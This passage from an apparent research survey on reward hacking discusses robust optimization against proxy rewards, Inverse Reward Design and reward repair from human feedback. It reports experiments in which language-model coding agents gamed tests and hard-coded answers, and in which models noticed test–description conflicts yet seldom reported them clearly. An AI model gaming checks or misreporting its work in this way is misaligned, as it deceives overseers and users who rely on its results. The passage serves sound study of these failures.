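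Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the system against the worst true reward compatible with that correlation. Let m be the new policy's average gain in proxy reward over the reference policy, in standard deviations. Let D measure how far its visits to states and actions have shifted. (Take the ratio of new visits to old for each state and action, subtract 1, square the result, and average over the old visits.) The gain in true reward, also in standard deviations, is then at least

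r·m − √(1 − r²) · √(D − m²).

With a correlation of 0.6 and a proxy gain of 1, this equals 0.6 − 0.8√(D − 1). When D is 1, its minimum here, the true reward must rise by at least 0.6. If D is 1.25, the guaranteed gain shrinks to 0.2. If D is 2, the true reward may have fallen by 0.2, although the proxy gain is still 1.

The guarantee covers only policies that never do anything the reference policy never does. If a robot arm's reference policy always stacks blocks carefully, the guarantee would stop applying as soon as the arm flipped a block. In practice, the limit on search relies on a trained classifier to estimate how far the policy has moved from the reference policy, and that estimate can be wrong. Liu and colleagues found that the classifier in the earlier method was undertrained, so policies still reached states the reference policy never visited. Training the classifier longer reduced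 this problem.

Their method had better worst-case results than the earlier one on simulators, including ones of traffic and a pandemic, and stayed competitive on the true reward. The better worst-case results are partly expected, since only their method was trained for the worst case. A variant that assumed the true reward was based on a known list of features did less well when the list left some out, such as the political cost of pandemic restrictions.

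The main drawback is that the system can't move far from what the reference policy already does. Designers also have to guess r. Guessing too low restricts the system unnecessarily, and guessing too high makes it seem safer than it is.

### Reading the specification as evidence

The methods so far accept the specification as given and limit how hard the system pursues it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead treats a written reward as evidence about what its designer wanted. It assumes that designers choose rewards that work well in the environments they have in mind:

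P(written reward | intent) ∝ exp(β × V),

where V is how good the resulting behaviour is, by the designer's real intent, in those environments. A larger β means a more careful designer. The system then uses Bayes' rule to work out which intents are plausible.

In the paper's example, a designer writes a reward for a robot with only grass and dirt paths in mind, and the robot later meets lava. The designer's environment had no lava, so the reward is poor evidence of whether lava is harmless or disastrous. A cautious robot therefore goes around it.

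The brick task, with illustrative numbers, shows both the benefit and the weakness. Suppose the designer wants either height or a proper stack, with equal prior probability. Flipping the brick is worth 1 to a designer who wants height and 0 to one who wants a stack, while careful stacking is worth 0.9 to both because it takes longer. The designer can write a reward for either goal, and writes the one for height.

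If blocks could not turn over in the environment where the designer tested the reward, both rewards led to stacking there, so the designer's choice between them leaves the two intents equally likely. In a new environment where blocks can turn over, flipping a block has an expected value of 0.5 and stacking it has 0.9, so the arm stacks it.

But Popov and colleagues' arm flipped the brick in the same environment they had designed the reward for. With β = 5, a designer who wanted a stack would choose the height reward there only about 1% of the time, compared with 62% for a designer who wanted height. The system then assigns a 98% probability to the designer having wanted height, so it flips the brick. The method protects against situations the designer never considered, but it can interpret a mistake about a familiar situation as what the designer intended.

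Human feedback can remove some of the guesswork. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, train a policy on a rough reward. They then show a person pairs of attempts, one by the new policy and one by a reference policy, and ask which is better. The system uses the answers to learn a correction that is added to the reward. If the reward ranked a pair wrongly, the method favors lowering the worse attempt's reward over raising the better one's, because most known cases of gaming involve rewards that are too high.

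This needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch, and the reference policy did not have to be good. But the comparisons in these experiments came from simulated judges. Real people comparing recordings can be fooled, as one was by the robot hand that hovered in front of a camera.

A system that infers people's intent from rewards or answers relies on a model of how intent leads to them. If the model leaves out the right intent, the system can't recover it by asking more questions. A system that is confident in its estimate of the intent will also eventually stop asking, a problem Yudkowsky calls "fully updated deference". It then optimises that estimate, which is itself an imperfect specification.

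Language models sometimes don't ask for clarification even when their reasoning identifies a problem. After their main experiment, Ozer and Nti tested two more models and examined all 467 episodes of cheating. In 97% of them, the model's reasoning identified the contradiction between the test and the description, but only 30% of the final reports explained it clearly. *SpecGuard* (2026) explores proving that the tests and the description conflict before the agent starts work, so that detection doesn't depend on the agent reporting the conflict. This requires translating the description into a formal language, with the risks of mistranslation already seen in mathematics.

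### Changing the content and changing the form

Several experiments have changed the specification while keeping the task and the model the same. Ozer and Nti added an instruction to their programming tasks saying that the description takes priority over any test that contradicts it, and that the model should leave such a test failing and report the conflict. Without the instruction, five of the seven models had cheated in 88% of comparable episodes. With it, none of the seven cheated in 280 episodes.

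The result is striking, but the tasks were small and the instruction named the exact conflict the models would face. A similarly strict instruction in *ImpossibleBench* worked much better on short puzzles than on larger software tasks.

In a smaller comparison by Gabor and colleagues, OpenAI's Codex wrote test answers directly into its program on 0.7% of 145 problems with sound tests and on four of nine problems whose tests rejected valid answers.

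All these changes altered the specification's content but kept its form. The instructions were in English before and after, the tests remained tests, and both specifications in the experiments by Yao and colleagues were rewards. Content can therefore matter a great deal at a given strength of search, more than reasoning effort or pressure has been shown to, but these results are not evidence for one form over another.

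No published experiment appears to hold the task, the learner and the amount of search fixed, vary only the form of the specification, and measure gaming. Roy and colleagues came close when they compared penalties with limits, but their agents trained for different lengths of time and they did not look for gaming. The repaired synthesis tools don't isolate the effect of form either, because they added a new requirement along with a new algorithm.

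Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as changing only the form. A goal and a reward of 1 for reaching it can be the same specification, and a fair experiment would then find no difference between them. When two forms do produce different results, often one makes it easier to include something that the other leaves out.

A more useful experiment would test that practical advantage. Researchers could give many designers the same task description and the same amount of time, and assign each a form of specification to write. They could then train identical learners on these specifications and count how many gamed them. Rani and colleagues did the first half of this experiment with goals and rewards, but their tasks gave participants little chance to overlook a relevant fact.
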